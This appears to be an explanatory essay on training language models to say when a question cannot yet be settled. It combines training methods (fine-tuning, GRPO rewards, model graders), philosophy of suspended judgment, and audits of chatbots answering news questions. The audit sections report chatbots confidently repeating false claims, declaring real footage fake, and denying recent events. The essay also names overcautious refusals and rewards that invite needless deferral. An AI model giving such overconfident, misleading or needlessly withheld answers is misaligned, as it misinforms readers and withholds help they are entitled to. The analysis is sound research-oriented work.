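# Training models to say that a question cannot yet be settled

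## What is the model supposed to say, and how are models trained to say things?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people can talk with. Some questions people ask chatbots can't be answered yet but probably will be later, such as who carried out an attack two hours ago. One way to handle such a question is to deliberately put off the verdict until stated conditions are met, such as the arrival of better evidence. Philosophers call this suspended judgment. A model that does this gives a suspended answer, which tells the reader that the question cannot yet be settled, why, and what would settle it. Researchers have trained models to hold back when a question lacks something the model needs to answer it, but mostly on questions where the missing piece never arrives. Far fewer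 have worked with evidence that arrives over time.

In an invented example, a warehouse burns down and people ask a chatbot whether it was arson. Two hours into the fire, the only evidence about the cause comes from one unnamed witness, who told a local radio station about a man running from the loading dock. On day two the police say only that they are investigating. On day nine a laboratory publishes a report that its chemists found petrol in debris from two separate spots on the floor, where the owners stored none, and the fire investigators conclude that somebody set the fire.

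The fire was arson, and that was already true on Monday, two hours after it began. A chatbot that answered "yes" then would have been right, which will matter for scoring replies. Here are five replies it might have given at that point.

| Kind of reply | Text of the reply at hour two |
|---|---|
| Definite answer | "Yes, it was arson. A man was seen running from the building." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss possible crimes or active investigations." |
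| Vague hedge | "Fires like this can have many causes. Some reports suggest suspicious circumstances, but the situation is complex and it is worth keeping an open mind." |
| Plain "I don't know" | "I don't know." |
| Suspended answer | "That can't be settled yet. The only sign of arson so far is one unnamed witness on local radio, and no investigator has given a cause. A laboratory report on the debris could show whether someone used petrol or something like it. I can find no such report yet, so ask again once there is one." |

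The definite answer is premature because one unnamed witness is not enough evidence for it. The refusal rests on a rule about crimes and would be the same on day nine. The hedge could apply to almost any fire. "I don't know" is true, but it doesn't tell readers what to look out for.

If the chatbot still gives the suspended answer on day nine, when the laboratory report is available, it makes the opposite mistake, a false suspension. Developers would therefore have to train it to update its answer as evidence arrives. It should give a suspended answer on Monday, much the same answer on Tuesday with the police statement added, and a plain "yes" on day nine, with the petrol as the reason.

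Enough people now get news from AI chatbots for the choice of reply to matter. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 15% of American adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never do. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news rose worldwide from 7% to 10% in a year. Of those users, 35% ask for the latest news and a third ask how reliable a news source is.

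Only 1% of American adults turn to a chatbot first when news breaks, according to a December 2025 survey by Pew Research Center. That figure leaves out the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of people surveyed across several countries had seen or used AI-generated answers or summaries in the past week, and that 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns its summaries off for some queries about breaking news and shows links to original reporting. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% of people always or often clicked through to the source. If the reply about the warehouse leaves out that the witness is unnamed, many readers will never find out.

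### Where the words and the evidence come from

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If the token "Yes" has a probability of 0.5 after the question about the warehouse, about half of all replies will open with "Yes" and continue from the claim that the fire was arson. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but they produce that text in the same way.

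The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The collection ends at a date called the training cutoff, so the model has no training data about later events such as this warehouse fire. Without another source, a chatbot can draw only on what people have written about warehouse fires in general.

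To get newer documents, the chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's input, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On Monday the search finds the radio item, and on day nine it finds the laboratory report. Experimenters can recreate Monday's situation long afterwards by giving a model only the documents that had appeared by that day, which is called time-sliced evidence. This works only if the model's training cutoff falls before the fire; otherwise the parameters may already contain the answer.

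Not every gap in the evidence is of this sort. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, to test whether models know when to hold back. They sorted the questions into six groups, and three of the groups come close to the warehouse without quite reaching it:

- "Stale" questions concern events after the model's pretraining. Somebody may well have published the answer, and a search could find it.
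- "Answer unknown" questions have no agreed answer, and more detail would not produce one.
- Questions with "underspecified context" lack a fact that they depend on. The researchers made some of these by taking ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

No search on Monday can find the laboratory report because nobody has written it yet. Unlike the sentences cut from a mathematics problem, though, the report will exist in nine days. A model could therefore learn to recognize a mathematics problem with sentences missing and still respond badly to the question about the fire.

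### How training changes the reply

Right after pretraining, a model only continues text. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual next stages: fine-tuning on examples, then optimisation on human feedback about which replies people like, and more recently optimisation on a reward that a program can check.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example replies and adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens of each example reply more probable. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, explains supervised learning using a simpler program, a classifier, which picks from a fixed list of answers. In Schuster's example, the training data pair measurements of a tumour with a label, "malignant" or "benign". A loss function adds up the penalties for wrong labels, and developers train the classifier to find the rule with the smallest total. The classifier can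 abstain, or give no answer, only if its designers add a third output to the two diagnoses. Schuster then asks how closely that output corresponds to suspended judgment in people.

A language model needs no extra output to say "that can't be settled yet", since the reply is a string of tokens like any other. The difficulty is making that reply probable given Monday's documents and improbable given day nine's. For the warehouse, the fine-tuning examples would pair the question and Monday's documents with "that can't be settled yet", and the same question and day nine's documents with "yes". Each example then has a time-indexed label, meaning the correct reply given the evidence available on that date.

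Writing good replies by hand is slow. Reinforcement learning takes less work because the model writes its own replies. Each reply receives a score, called the reward, and training updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. In mathematics, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one.

That kind of reward can also make models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 models, using the copies that the developers released after each training stage. Training after pretraining made the models abstain more often where they should, except on questions with missing context, but the last stage, which used a checkable reward, then lowered abstention. These models are older, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones behave.

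Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way of turning rewards into updates. "Policy" is the field's word for the model in its role of choosing what to write. The model writes several replies to one prompt, each reply $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method compares that reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

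Here $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are, and $A_i$ is the reply's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in replies with a negative one. Limits are placed on how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose the group is the five replies in the table, and the developers score the suspended answer 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and the rest 0. The mean score is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The suspended answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.75, "I don't know" gets 0.5, and the other three get −0.75 each.

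"I don't know" gets a positive advantage here only because most of the other replies in the group scored lower. In a group with four suspended answers, the average would be 0.9, and the same reply with the same reward would get a negative advantage. If all five replies were definite answers, all would score 0, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. A model that never writes a suspended answer is never rewarded for writing one, which is a good reason to fine-tune it on some examples first.

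A grader still has to decide which replies earn the 0.5. No short program can tell a suspended answer from a vague hedge, so developers often use a second language model. They give it the question, the reply and written instructions, and it returns a score or a verdict. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to judge whether a reply abstained. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The researchers used this grader to evaluate models, not to train them. If it assigned rewards in training with the same error rate, it would misjudge about one reply in eight.

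A better grader would not be enough, because its instructions matter too. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly, as refraining from a direct answer, including by expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. Under this definition, "I don't know" and the suspended answer both count as a "yes", and the vague hedge probably does too. That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures only whether a model held back. To reward suspended answers specifically, a grader would also have to check whether the reply names the missing evidence, and it would need documents from the time to confirm that the evidence was missing.

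### Stated confidence

A chatbot can also answer with a probability. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often such statements prove true. Suppose a chatbot gives a 70% chance of arson two hours into each of 100 fires. If investigators eventually find arson in about 70 of them, the chatbot is well calibrated at that level. If they find it in only 40, the chatbot was badly overconfident. Nobody can check calibration from a single fire or before investigators have determined the causes.

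A model can be well calibrated without much insight. If 30 in every 100 warehouse fires are arson, a chatbot that always answers "30%" is perfectly calibrated, even if it has read nothing about any of them. The earlier research that Kirichenko and colleagues review is mixed. Several studies found that models' stated confidence is unreliable and generalizes poorly to new settings, while others improved it through fine-tuning or careful prompting. Even when the estimate is good, someone who reads "70%" does not learn that it rests on one unnamed witness, or that a laboratory report could change it.

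## How does suspended judgment differ from refusal, hedging and not knowing?

A chatbot that answers "70%" and one that answers "ask again once the laboratory has reported" are doing different things, though neither says yes or no. Philosophers have argued in some detail about how these replies differ, but they have people in mind, who have beliefs and intentions, and it isn't obvious that a language model has either. Their distinctions are still the best starting point for deciding which reply to train, because each comes with cases that show where a looser definition fails.

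Philosophers mostly agree that suspending judgment is more than having no opinion, but they disagree about what else it requires. A rock has no opinion about the weather, but it isn't suspending judgment. Neither were cave dwellers, who had no opinion about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, an example that Archer's *The Attitude of Agnosticism* takes from the philosopher Jane Friedman.

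### An open question or a postponed verdict?

In *Why Suspend Judging?*, Friedman (2017) argues that people suspend judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. In her sense, people are inquiring if they have the question on their agenda, would at least mildly like to close it, and are sensitive to information that bears on it, even if they aren't actively looking for evidence. Someone who says "I don't know" and forgets the matter may therefore not be suspending judgment.

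She argues for the link in both directions. It sounds wrong to say "Bob went to the party, but I wonder whether he went". She thinks this is because wondering always includes suspending judgment, which clashes with knowing. Her example for the other direction is the question of what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Once people realise that Jefferson had no Ferrari, it makes no sense to inquire into its colour or to suspend judgment on it. This is what one would expect if suspending judgment is a way of inquiring.

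Friedman (2024), in *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, adds that people suspend judgment on questions, not statements. Someone who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgment on what the Earth's core is made of, even though "sulphur" is a possible answer and they can't have any view about that answer. This fits chatbots well, since users often ask who or why without a list of possible answers.

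Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, objects that Friedman's arguments prove too much. The same reasoning would show that anyone who is inquiring, curious, wondering or investigating has all of these attitudes. His counterexample is a mildly depressed detective who collects evidence about a stolen bicycle because it is his job, but isn't curious about who took it. Archer disputes the link between inquiring and suspending judgment, arguing that people sometimes inquire into things they already believe, to turn belief into knowledge or knowledge into certainty. People can also be agnostic about a question they know to be unanswerable, with no motive to inquire into it.

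Matthew McGrath, a philosopher at Rutgers University, takes the word "suspend" more literally. To suspend a meeting that hasn't started is to put it off. McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, defines suspending judgment as putting judgment off: a person leaves the question undecided because they aim to decide it later, or once some condition holds that they don't yet think holds. He separates this from several things that the same phrase often covers:

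- Agnosticism is a middling level of confidence, too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Writing in 2019, McGrath was agnostic about whether Donald Trump would win re-election.
- Inquiry is aiming to find out the answer.
- Refraining is leaving a question undecided on purpose, with or without a plan to return to it. Someone who hears a boring question, sees that they don't know and drops it has only refrained.
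- Suspension is refraining with postponement. Judges tell jurors to suspend judgment until they have heard all the evidence. A juror might comply by putting the question out of mind altogether, and then she arguably has no level of confidence either.

On this account, inquiry and suspension can each occur without the other. McGrath's *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?* describes a baseball umpire in the instant after a pitch, trying to decide whether it was a strike. The umpire is inquiring, but he isn't putting off judgment. Someone whose evidence is hopelessly muddled may stop inquiring and still plan to return to the question if better evidence comes out next year.

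Friedman replies that people are curious about far more questions than they are working on at any moment, so shelving an investigation doesn't end their interest in the question. In a harder case from McGrath, a person waiting for a report that will show whether somebody should lose their job makes themselves incurious to avoid jumping to a conclusion before it arrives. Friedman answers that if the interest has really gone, the person is no longer suspending judgment and merely has no opinion.

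It is hard to see what would settle that exchange, but it matters little for training, because the reader of a chatbot's reply usually does want the answer. McGrath's definition is the more useful of the two here because it includes a condition, which a reply can state and anyone can later check.

### Why better evidence tomorrow matters today

McGrath's main example, which he borrows from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, is a medical test. A person has several times had patches of skin that looked as if they might be cancer, and the tests came back negative every time. Now new spots have appeared, and the person has good but not conclusive reason to think they are harmless. The doctor orders a test anyway, which will give a definitive result in a few days. The person seems to have a good reason to suspend judgment, because the result is on its way.

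This is puzzling on the traditional view of justification, which holds that the right attitude to a claim depends only on the strength of one's current evidence. A result that nobody has yet isn't evidence. Knowing that the laboratory will report on Friday doesn't change how likely the spots are to be cancer, so it is unclear how it could be a reason for any attitude.

McGrath answers that a person's level of confidence and their decision to make up their mind now or later need separate justifications. Confidence should depend only on present evidence, so Friday's test shouldn't change it. But the decision, like other choices about timing, depends partly on facts about the future, because a belief formed on Friday is more likely to be true.

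An ongoing investigation can be a reason to put off a verdict, but it doesn't justify the common mistake of describing lopsided evidence as evenly balanced. If the patient's history makes the spots very probably harmless, a pending test doesn't make the odds fifty-fifty.

McGrath also gives the opposite case, in which someone is reading the only record of whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture, and an official is about to destroy it. If the document leaves the matter at fifty-fifty, agnosticism is right. But there is no point in putting off the verdict, and "it's too early to say" would be misleading, because the evidence will never be better than it is now.

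Archer objects to this account. He recognises only two ways of being neutral, the state of agnosticism and the act of withholding judgment, and denies that McGrath's suspension is a third. That may be right about minds, since postponing judgment could just be withholding it with a plan to return to the question. But the replies "I can't say" and "I can't say until Friday" would still differ, and the second is more useful to a reader.

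McGrath himself raises the awkward point that people can postpone judgment for bad reasons. An offer of $1,000 to suspend judgment seems to be a coherent reason to do so, though it could never be evidence for a belief. He leaves open how to distinguish the reasons that count for someone seeking the truth. A training reward for suspended answers is similar to the $1,000. Unless the reward depends on the state of the evidence, it encourages a model to put questions off whether or not it could judge them better later.

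### Evidence in hand but not yet worked through

Julia Staffel, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, accepts McGrath's distinction but thinks it can't handle every case. She compares two versions of a murder investigation in *Suspension in Inquiry*.

In one version, Detective Fletcher knows many facts about the case, but they don't identify the killer. DNA results arrive tomorrow and will probably be decisive. This version fits McGrath's account easily. Fletcher is agnostic because her evidence is inconclusive, and she suspends judgment because better evidence is coming.

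In the other version, the facts Fletcher already has point to the gardener. She would see this if she thought for another couple of hours, but it is late and she has decided to wait for the DNA results. Staffel's intuition is that Fletcher is still justified in being agnostic tonight. Standard theories imply that she isn't, because on those theories a person's confidence should match all the evidence they have, and Fletcher's evidence supports high confidence that the gardener did it.

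Staffel thinks that if we excused Fletcher because she hasn't noticed the connection, we would have to excuse too many people. In Staffel's example, Detective Tupper jumps to a conclusion and overlooks a fact he already has that undermines it, and nobody would say that the oversight makes his belief justified.

Her solution is to distinguish transitional attitudes, which people hold while they are still reasoning, from terminal attitudes, which they hold as the conclusion. A transitional attitude is rational if it fits the evidence considered so far and the way the person has considered it, provided the method is sensible, which rules out consulting only astrological data about a murder. A terminal attitude must fit the total evidence to be rational. Fletcher's agnosticism is rational because she is still reasoning, but Tupper has reached a conclusion, and his belief doesn't fit the total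 evidence.

Staffel admits that her account needs two standards of justification where traditional theories need only one. A simpler alternative would be to say that reasoning creates new evidence, so that Fletcher's evidence doesn't point to the gardener until she makes the connection. Staffel argues that this leads to a regress. If seeing that the evidence supports a conclusion adds to the evidence, Fletcher then has to see that the enlarged evidence supports the conclusion, which adds to the evidence again, and so on. A defender can avoid the regress by denying one of the assumptions behind it, but Staffel argues that denying any of them also gives up the explanation of Fletcher's case. Readers who don't share Staffel's intuition about Fletcher will see less need for a second standard.

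A language model can have every relevant document in its input and still write "that can't be settled yet" because it stopped reasoning too soon. It can reasonably write "not clear so far" halfway through its intermediate text, but the reply that the user reads is a conclusion, and a grader should judge it against everything in the documents. By that standard, a suspended answer about the gardener is a false suspension. If the model has run out of time, the accurate reply is that it hasn't finished going through the file.

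### What can a machine do?

Schuster studies abstention in classifiers, such as a program that names the breed of a dog in a picture, and finds that whether it resembles suspended judgment depends on how the classifier is built.

In what Schuster calls an attached system, a separate component abstains. Typically the classifier picks "Husky", and the component then blocks that answer if the classifier's certainty is below a threshold. Schuster doesn't count this as suspension, because the system has already answered the question about the dog and abstains on the separate question of whether that answer is certain enough. In a merged system, the classifier learns during training to abstain as one of its possible responses to the picture, which is closer to what philosophers describe as suspension.

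The design also affects how an abstention can be explained. An attached system of this kind can report only that certainty was too low, while a merged one can, in principle, identify what in the picture led it to abstain. Schuster describes an experiment in which researchers gave random labels to a tenth of the training images and marked those images with a smudge. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged pictures, although none of the labels was "abstain", and a heat map of the areas that mattered for its abstentions highlighted the smudge.

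Schuster excludes text-generating systems, so the comparison applies to them only loosely. Still, it suggests that a chatbot whose software simply replaces low-confidence answers with "I'm not sure" has no way to tell users what evidence is missing.

On McGrath's definition, suspending judgment also involves a plan to come back to the question, which neither design provides. A classifier that abstains on a picture has no such plan. Most chatbots are much the same, because nothing brings the model back to the question after it has replied unless the software stores a reminder. The plan therefore has to be stated in the reply, where the reader can act on it.

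Developers can avoid having to settle whether a model has beliefs by defining the target by behaviour, and Masny's account of suspended judgment shows how. On his view, a person suspends judgment on a claim when they neither believe nor disbelieve it, believe that this is their position, and intend to reach a judgment. He supports including the intention with the example of Ada, a traveller who says she is suspending judgment on whether her flight will be delayed. Minutes before departure, she hears an official announcement that the plane needs an hour-long repair, yet she still says she is suspending judgment. She has made a mistake, and Masny thinks the intention explains it, because intending to reach a judgment would have committed her to responding to the announcement. He concedes that the argument isn't decisive, since a general duty to follow one's evidence might explain her failure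 just as well.

Either way, the case provides a test based only on behaviour. A tester gives a model the documents from before the announcement, then adds the announcement and checks whether the reply changes. If the tester adds an irrelevant document instead, the reply should stay the same. Ada's opening statement was perfectly good, so no single reply can pass this test, however well it reads, and suspended judgment as behaviour has to be a pattern across several replies.

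### A checklist for a suspended answer

A single reply can still have the right form. Four requirements follow from the accounts above:

1. It gives no verdict. It may give a probability, because a level of confidence is compatible with putting the verdict off.
2. It reports what the present evidence shows, including which way it leans.
3. It names what is missing, specifically enough that a reader would recognise it on arrival.
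4. It says what would change the reply, ideally which finding would lead to "yes" and which to "no".

All but the second come from McGrath's idea of postponing judgment until a condition is met. People can suspend judgment without reporting the evidence, as the juror who stops thinking about the case does. But someone who asks a chatbot a question wants to know what the evidence shows so far, and a grader can check the report against the documents.

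McGrath describes a real case in which someone tweeted a photograph of buses parked in Austin, Texas, and said they had brought in people protesting against Trump. Many Twitter users concluded that the protests were fake. The buses were there for an unrelated conference. An answer that suspended judgment at the time could have been: "The photo shows parked buses but not who rode in them. The bus company should know whether a protest group hired them, which would settle whether the tweet is right about the buses."

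A refusal, a vague hedge or a plain "I don't know" would also have withheld a verdict on the buses, but none would have met the third or fourth requirement.

A reply that meets the checklist is a suspended answer, but it may not be the correct reply. In Fletcher's second case, a model could write four sentences about the DNA results that meet the checklist and still be wrong, because the evidence in the file already points to the gardener. Graders need to check separately whether the reply has the right form and whether the evidence is sufficient to settle the question.

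### Hard cases

**No evidence will ever settle it.** Friedman gives the example of how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, and thinks a person may stay curious about this even knowing that no more evidence is available. Masny disagrees, arguing that suspending judgment involves intending to judge, and that intending to answer an unanswerable question makes no more sense than intending to jump across the English Channel. Masny's view gives the better rule for chatbots. If no record survives, a reply can't honestly meet the fourth requirement, so it should say that the question can't be answered and why. That is an abstention, and "not yet" would be misleading. If there is a slim chance of new evidence, the reply can say so, as long as it also says how slim. The question about Jefferson's Ferrari is simpler, because the reply should just point out that he didn't have one.

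**The question is ambiguous.** Suppose a user asks "Did Georgia win?" and could mean the country or the American university. A reply might give no verdict, lay out both results, identify the missing information as which team the user means, and promise an answer once that is clear. It would seem to meet every requirement, even though both results are settled. The third requirement therefore has to mean missing evidence about the world, not missing information about what the user meant. The sensible reply is to ask which team the user means, or to answer for both. The mathematics problems with deleted sentences in *AbstentionBench* belong here too, since only the user could supply what is missing.

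**Some questions are matters of taste.** No evidence will show whether liquorice is nicer than chocolate, so there is nothing to wait for. But many practical questions mix taste with fact. Staffel mentions someone choosing a phone plan the day before *Consumer Reports* publishes a guide to them. The guide might settle which plan has the best coverage, so the model can reasonably put off answering that part. It is up to the person to decide how much coverage matters to them.

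**Somebody settled the question after the model's training cutoff.** Suppose a model's training data end in March, and in July a user asks it who won an election held in June. "That can't be settled yet" would be false, because officials have counted the votes and the model just doesn't have the result. The model should say when its information ends and suggest a search, or run one if it can. If the search finds nothing, "I can find no result" is safer than "there is no result", because the search may have missed it.

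**The question asks for a forecast.** "Who will win next month's election?" is strictly unsettled until the vote, and a reply that advised waiting for the result could meet the whole checklist. But that advice would be useless to someone who needs to plan before the vote, so the reply should instead give a probability and the grounds for it. In the warehouse case, the cause of the fire was already a fact, and a reader could often wait to learn it. Developers who write training labels for forecasts should use probabilities too, and keep "not yet settled" for questions where the asker can wait.

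A suspended answer can still say how likely each outcome is. If a patient's skin spots are about 90 per cent likely to be harmless and a definitive test is pending, "They're harmless" goes further than the evidence, while "We can't know until the test" leaves out most of what the patient would like to hear. A better reply is that the spots are probably harmless, about nine chances in ten, that the result in a few days will settle it, and that the patient shouldn't skip the appointment. This reply still suspends judgment because it leaves the question open and says what will settle it.

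If no test were coming, "probably harmless, about nine in ten" would be the best possible answer. The level of confidence is the same whether or not a test is coming, so a percentage alone can't separate settled replies from unsettled ones. For example, someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets can be 99.99% confident of losing and still sensibly keep the ticket until the draw. Where to draw the line between settled and unsettled depends on the consequences of a mistake and of waiting, and whoever labels the training examples has to draw it before finding out how each case ended.

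## How do AI systems answer while a story is still developing?

In most tests of chatbots on news, the testers wait until they know how a story ended, write down the right answers, and then check whether the chatbots gave them. This can catch a chatbot repeating a hoax, but it can't show whether the chatbot should have held back, because a lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer with good evidence behind it.

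### Before and after somebody publishes the answer

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, came closer to testing models while a story was still developing. In February 2026 its reporters began questioning language models just before they published a fact check, and again afterwards. For each claim, a reporter sent ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and several of Google's Gemini models a neutral question that an ordinary reader might ask. The reporters recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

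Full Fact lists 39 errors, 33 from before the fact checks appeared and six from afterwards. Five of the six repeat an earlier error, so if the reporters asked every question again afterwards, 28 of the 33 original errors had disappeared. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and all three gave corrected answers after the article came out. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

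The models were sometimes too skeptical as well as too trusting. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that genuine footage of a market fire in 2020 was AI-generated, and gave the same answer after the fact check. Some of the wrong answers were also very specific. When shown a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT replied that it matched footage of a residential building on a named street in Tel Aviv, which an Israeli outlet had first posted on 26 October 2024. Nothing in the reply indicated that the model had failed to identify the video.

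Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website consistently rejected the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact contacted it about the errors, and by then a model could find published fact checks. OpenAI objected, more convincingly, that the prompts contained links to social media posts and not the pictures or videos themselves. A model that can't open a link can't examine the picture, but it should say so rather than declare the picture genuine.

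Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims with and without summaries of fact checks by the American site PolitiFact. The best score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 without the summaries and 0.90 with them. A fact check normally includes a verdict, so the models may have needed to do little more than read it. This suggests that their performance depends heavily on a published answer, which does not exist in the first hours of a story.

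Good sources don't always prevent errors either. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of chatbots' replies on news, with rates from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Anthropic's Claude had the best average source quality in that evaluation, but 41% of its replies contained an error.

The most encouraging result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and in mid-July 2026 put all 30 to six popular chatbots with internet access. On average, the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The AI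 summaries above search results did worse, and those in Microsoft's Bing failed more than half the time.

One of the questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and Kremlin-aligned outlets had blamed Ukraine. All six chatbots pointed out the mistake. But by then the shelling was at least two weeks old, and NewsGuard had written fact checks on all 15 stories. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Those conditions are often present in the first hours of big stories.

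NPR's scoring suited stories with known answers. A reply to a neutral question succeeded only if it opened with a direct and accurate yes or no. A reply that opened with "nobody has confirmed this yet" would have counted as muddled at best, which NPR treated as a failure. That rule was reasonable in July for a story from June, but it would have penalised a careful reply on the day of the shelling.

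NewsGuard's own audits also hint that timing matters. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots failed on 25% of prompts, compared with 40% in June. The company suggests that June had more fast-moving news, which developed faster than the fact checks chatbots could find online. But NewsGuard tests different claims each month, so July's may have been easier.

### Fewer chatbots decline to answer

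NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard links the two changes. Earlier chatbots often replied that their training data ended before the event, or declined to discuss a sensitive topic. Once developers connected them to web search, the chatbots answered every question, sometimes from unreliable sites.

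NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false replies, 38 non-responses and 198 corrections among 330 replies for June 2025. The table also gives figures for July and for August of both years. The August figures for corrections are the total minus the other two columns.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
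| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Corrections rose over the year as well, from 51% to 65%, which accounts for 14 of the 31 points by which non-responses fell. False replies account for the other 17. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. The chatbots also became less reliable when they answered. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts, and about 26% of those answers (18/69) were false. A year later they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were false.

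The headline about a doubling should be read with some caution. False replies rose by 15 points between July and August 2025 alone, almost as much as over the whole year, so the choice of claims probably affects the results a great deal. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a later test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims, in which the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. That rate is lower than in August 2025 and about the same as in June.

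The NewsGuard figures don't separate answers that say a question can't be settled yet from refusals and replies about training cutoffs, so it is unclear how many such answers disappeared along with the other non-responses. NewsGuard's fail rate adds non-responses to false replies, so declining to answer counts against a chatbot as much as repeating a hoax, which encourages guessing.

Public broadcasters noticed the same change. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 replies collected in late May and early June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the replies, most often with the sources (31%) or the accuracy (20%). Across a wider set of 3,113 questions, the assistants refused to answer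 only 17, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

One BBC journalist complained that Gemini, like the other assistants, never simply said "we don't know" and filled the gap with explanation. The journalist added that a good reporter would explain the limits of what is known. The EBU also published a guide to such faults. It lists both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident, which an assistant would avoid by saying that the question cannot yet be settled.

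The broadcasters' results also suggest that AI assistants have more trouble with changing facts than with fixed ones. Setting aside problems with sources, the journalists found significant faults in 47% of replies about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates. A report of a death toll from the first day and one from a week later may both have been accurate when they appeared, but a chatbot that mixes them can produce an account that was never true.

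### Three different faults

The audits group together errors that need different remedies. One such error is repeating an early false report. NPR's test included the claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there in 2025. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media.

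Meta AI wrote in the sixth paragraph of its reply that it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government. By then, most of the reply had supported the claim without giving the reader any reason to doubt it. The reply would have come much closer to withholding judgment if it had opened with the lack of confirmation and left out the supposed magazine report. A model can avoid this fault by checking where a report came from and saying early in the reply if nobody has confirmed it.

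In a second kind of error, a chatbot denies something that has already happened. The EBU study includes a case with clear dates:

- On 21 April 2025 Pope Francis died, and Leo XIV succeeded him.
- On 28 May ChatGPT, answering Yle in Swedish, named Francis as the current leader of the Catholic Church.
- On 29 May Gemini gave the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same answer.
- On 30 May Copilot also told NOS that Francis was the current pope, and in the same reply gave the date of his death.

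A model without newer documents would understandably make this mistake, because years of training text name Francis as pope. Copilot's reply is stranger, because the text included the fact that contradicted its answer. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station on a trip planned for eight days.

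Suspending judgment wouldn't fix these errors, because it had been clear for weeks who was pope. The model needed to search and prioritize the newer document. Chatbots still make this kind of error. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and closely examined the replies to 22 of the questions. Many replies were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy.

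A chatbot can also reach a premature conclusion by deciding a question that is still open. Suspended answers are meant to prevent this fault, but the audits provide the least evidence about it. To demonstrate it, a tester has to know what evidence existed when the chatbot replied. Full Fact's first round comes closest. Before Full Fact published its article, Grok answered that an AI-generated picture of Jewish charity ambulances on fire showed the real scene of an arson attack in Golders Green, London. That was wrong, but it is unclear whether Grok should have called the picture fake or said it couldn't tell yet, because that depends on whether a careful look at the picture was enough to expose it.

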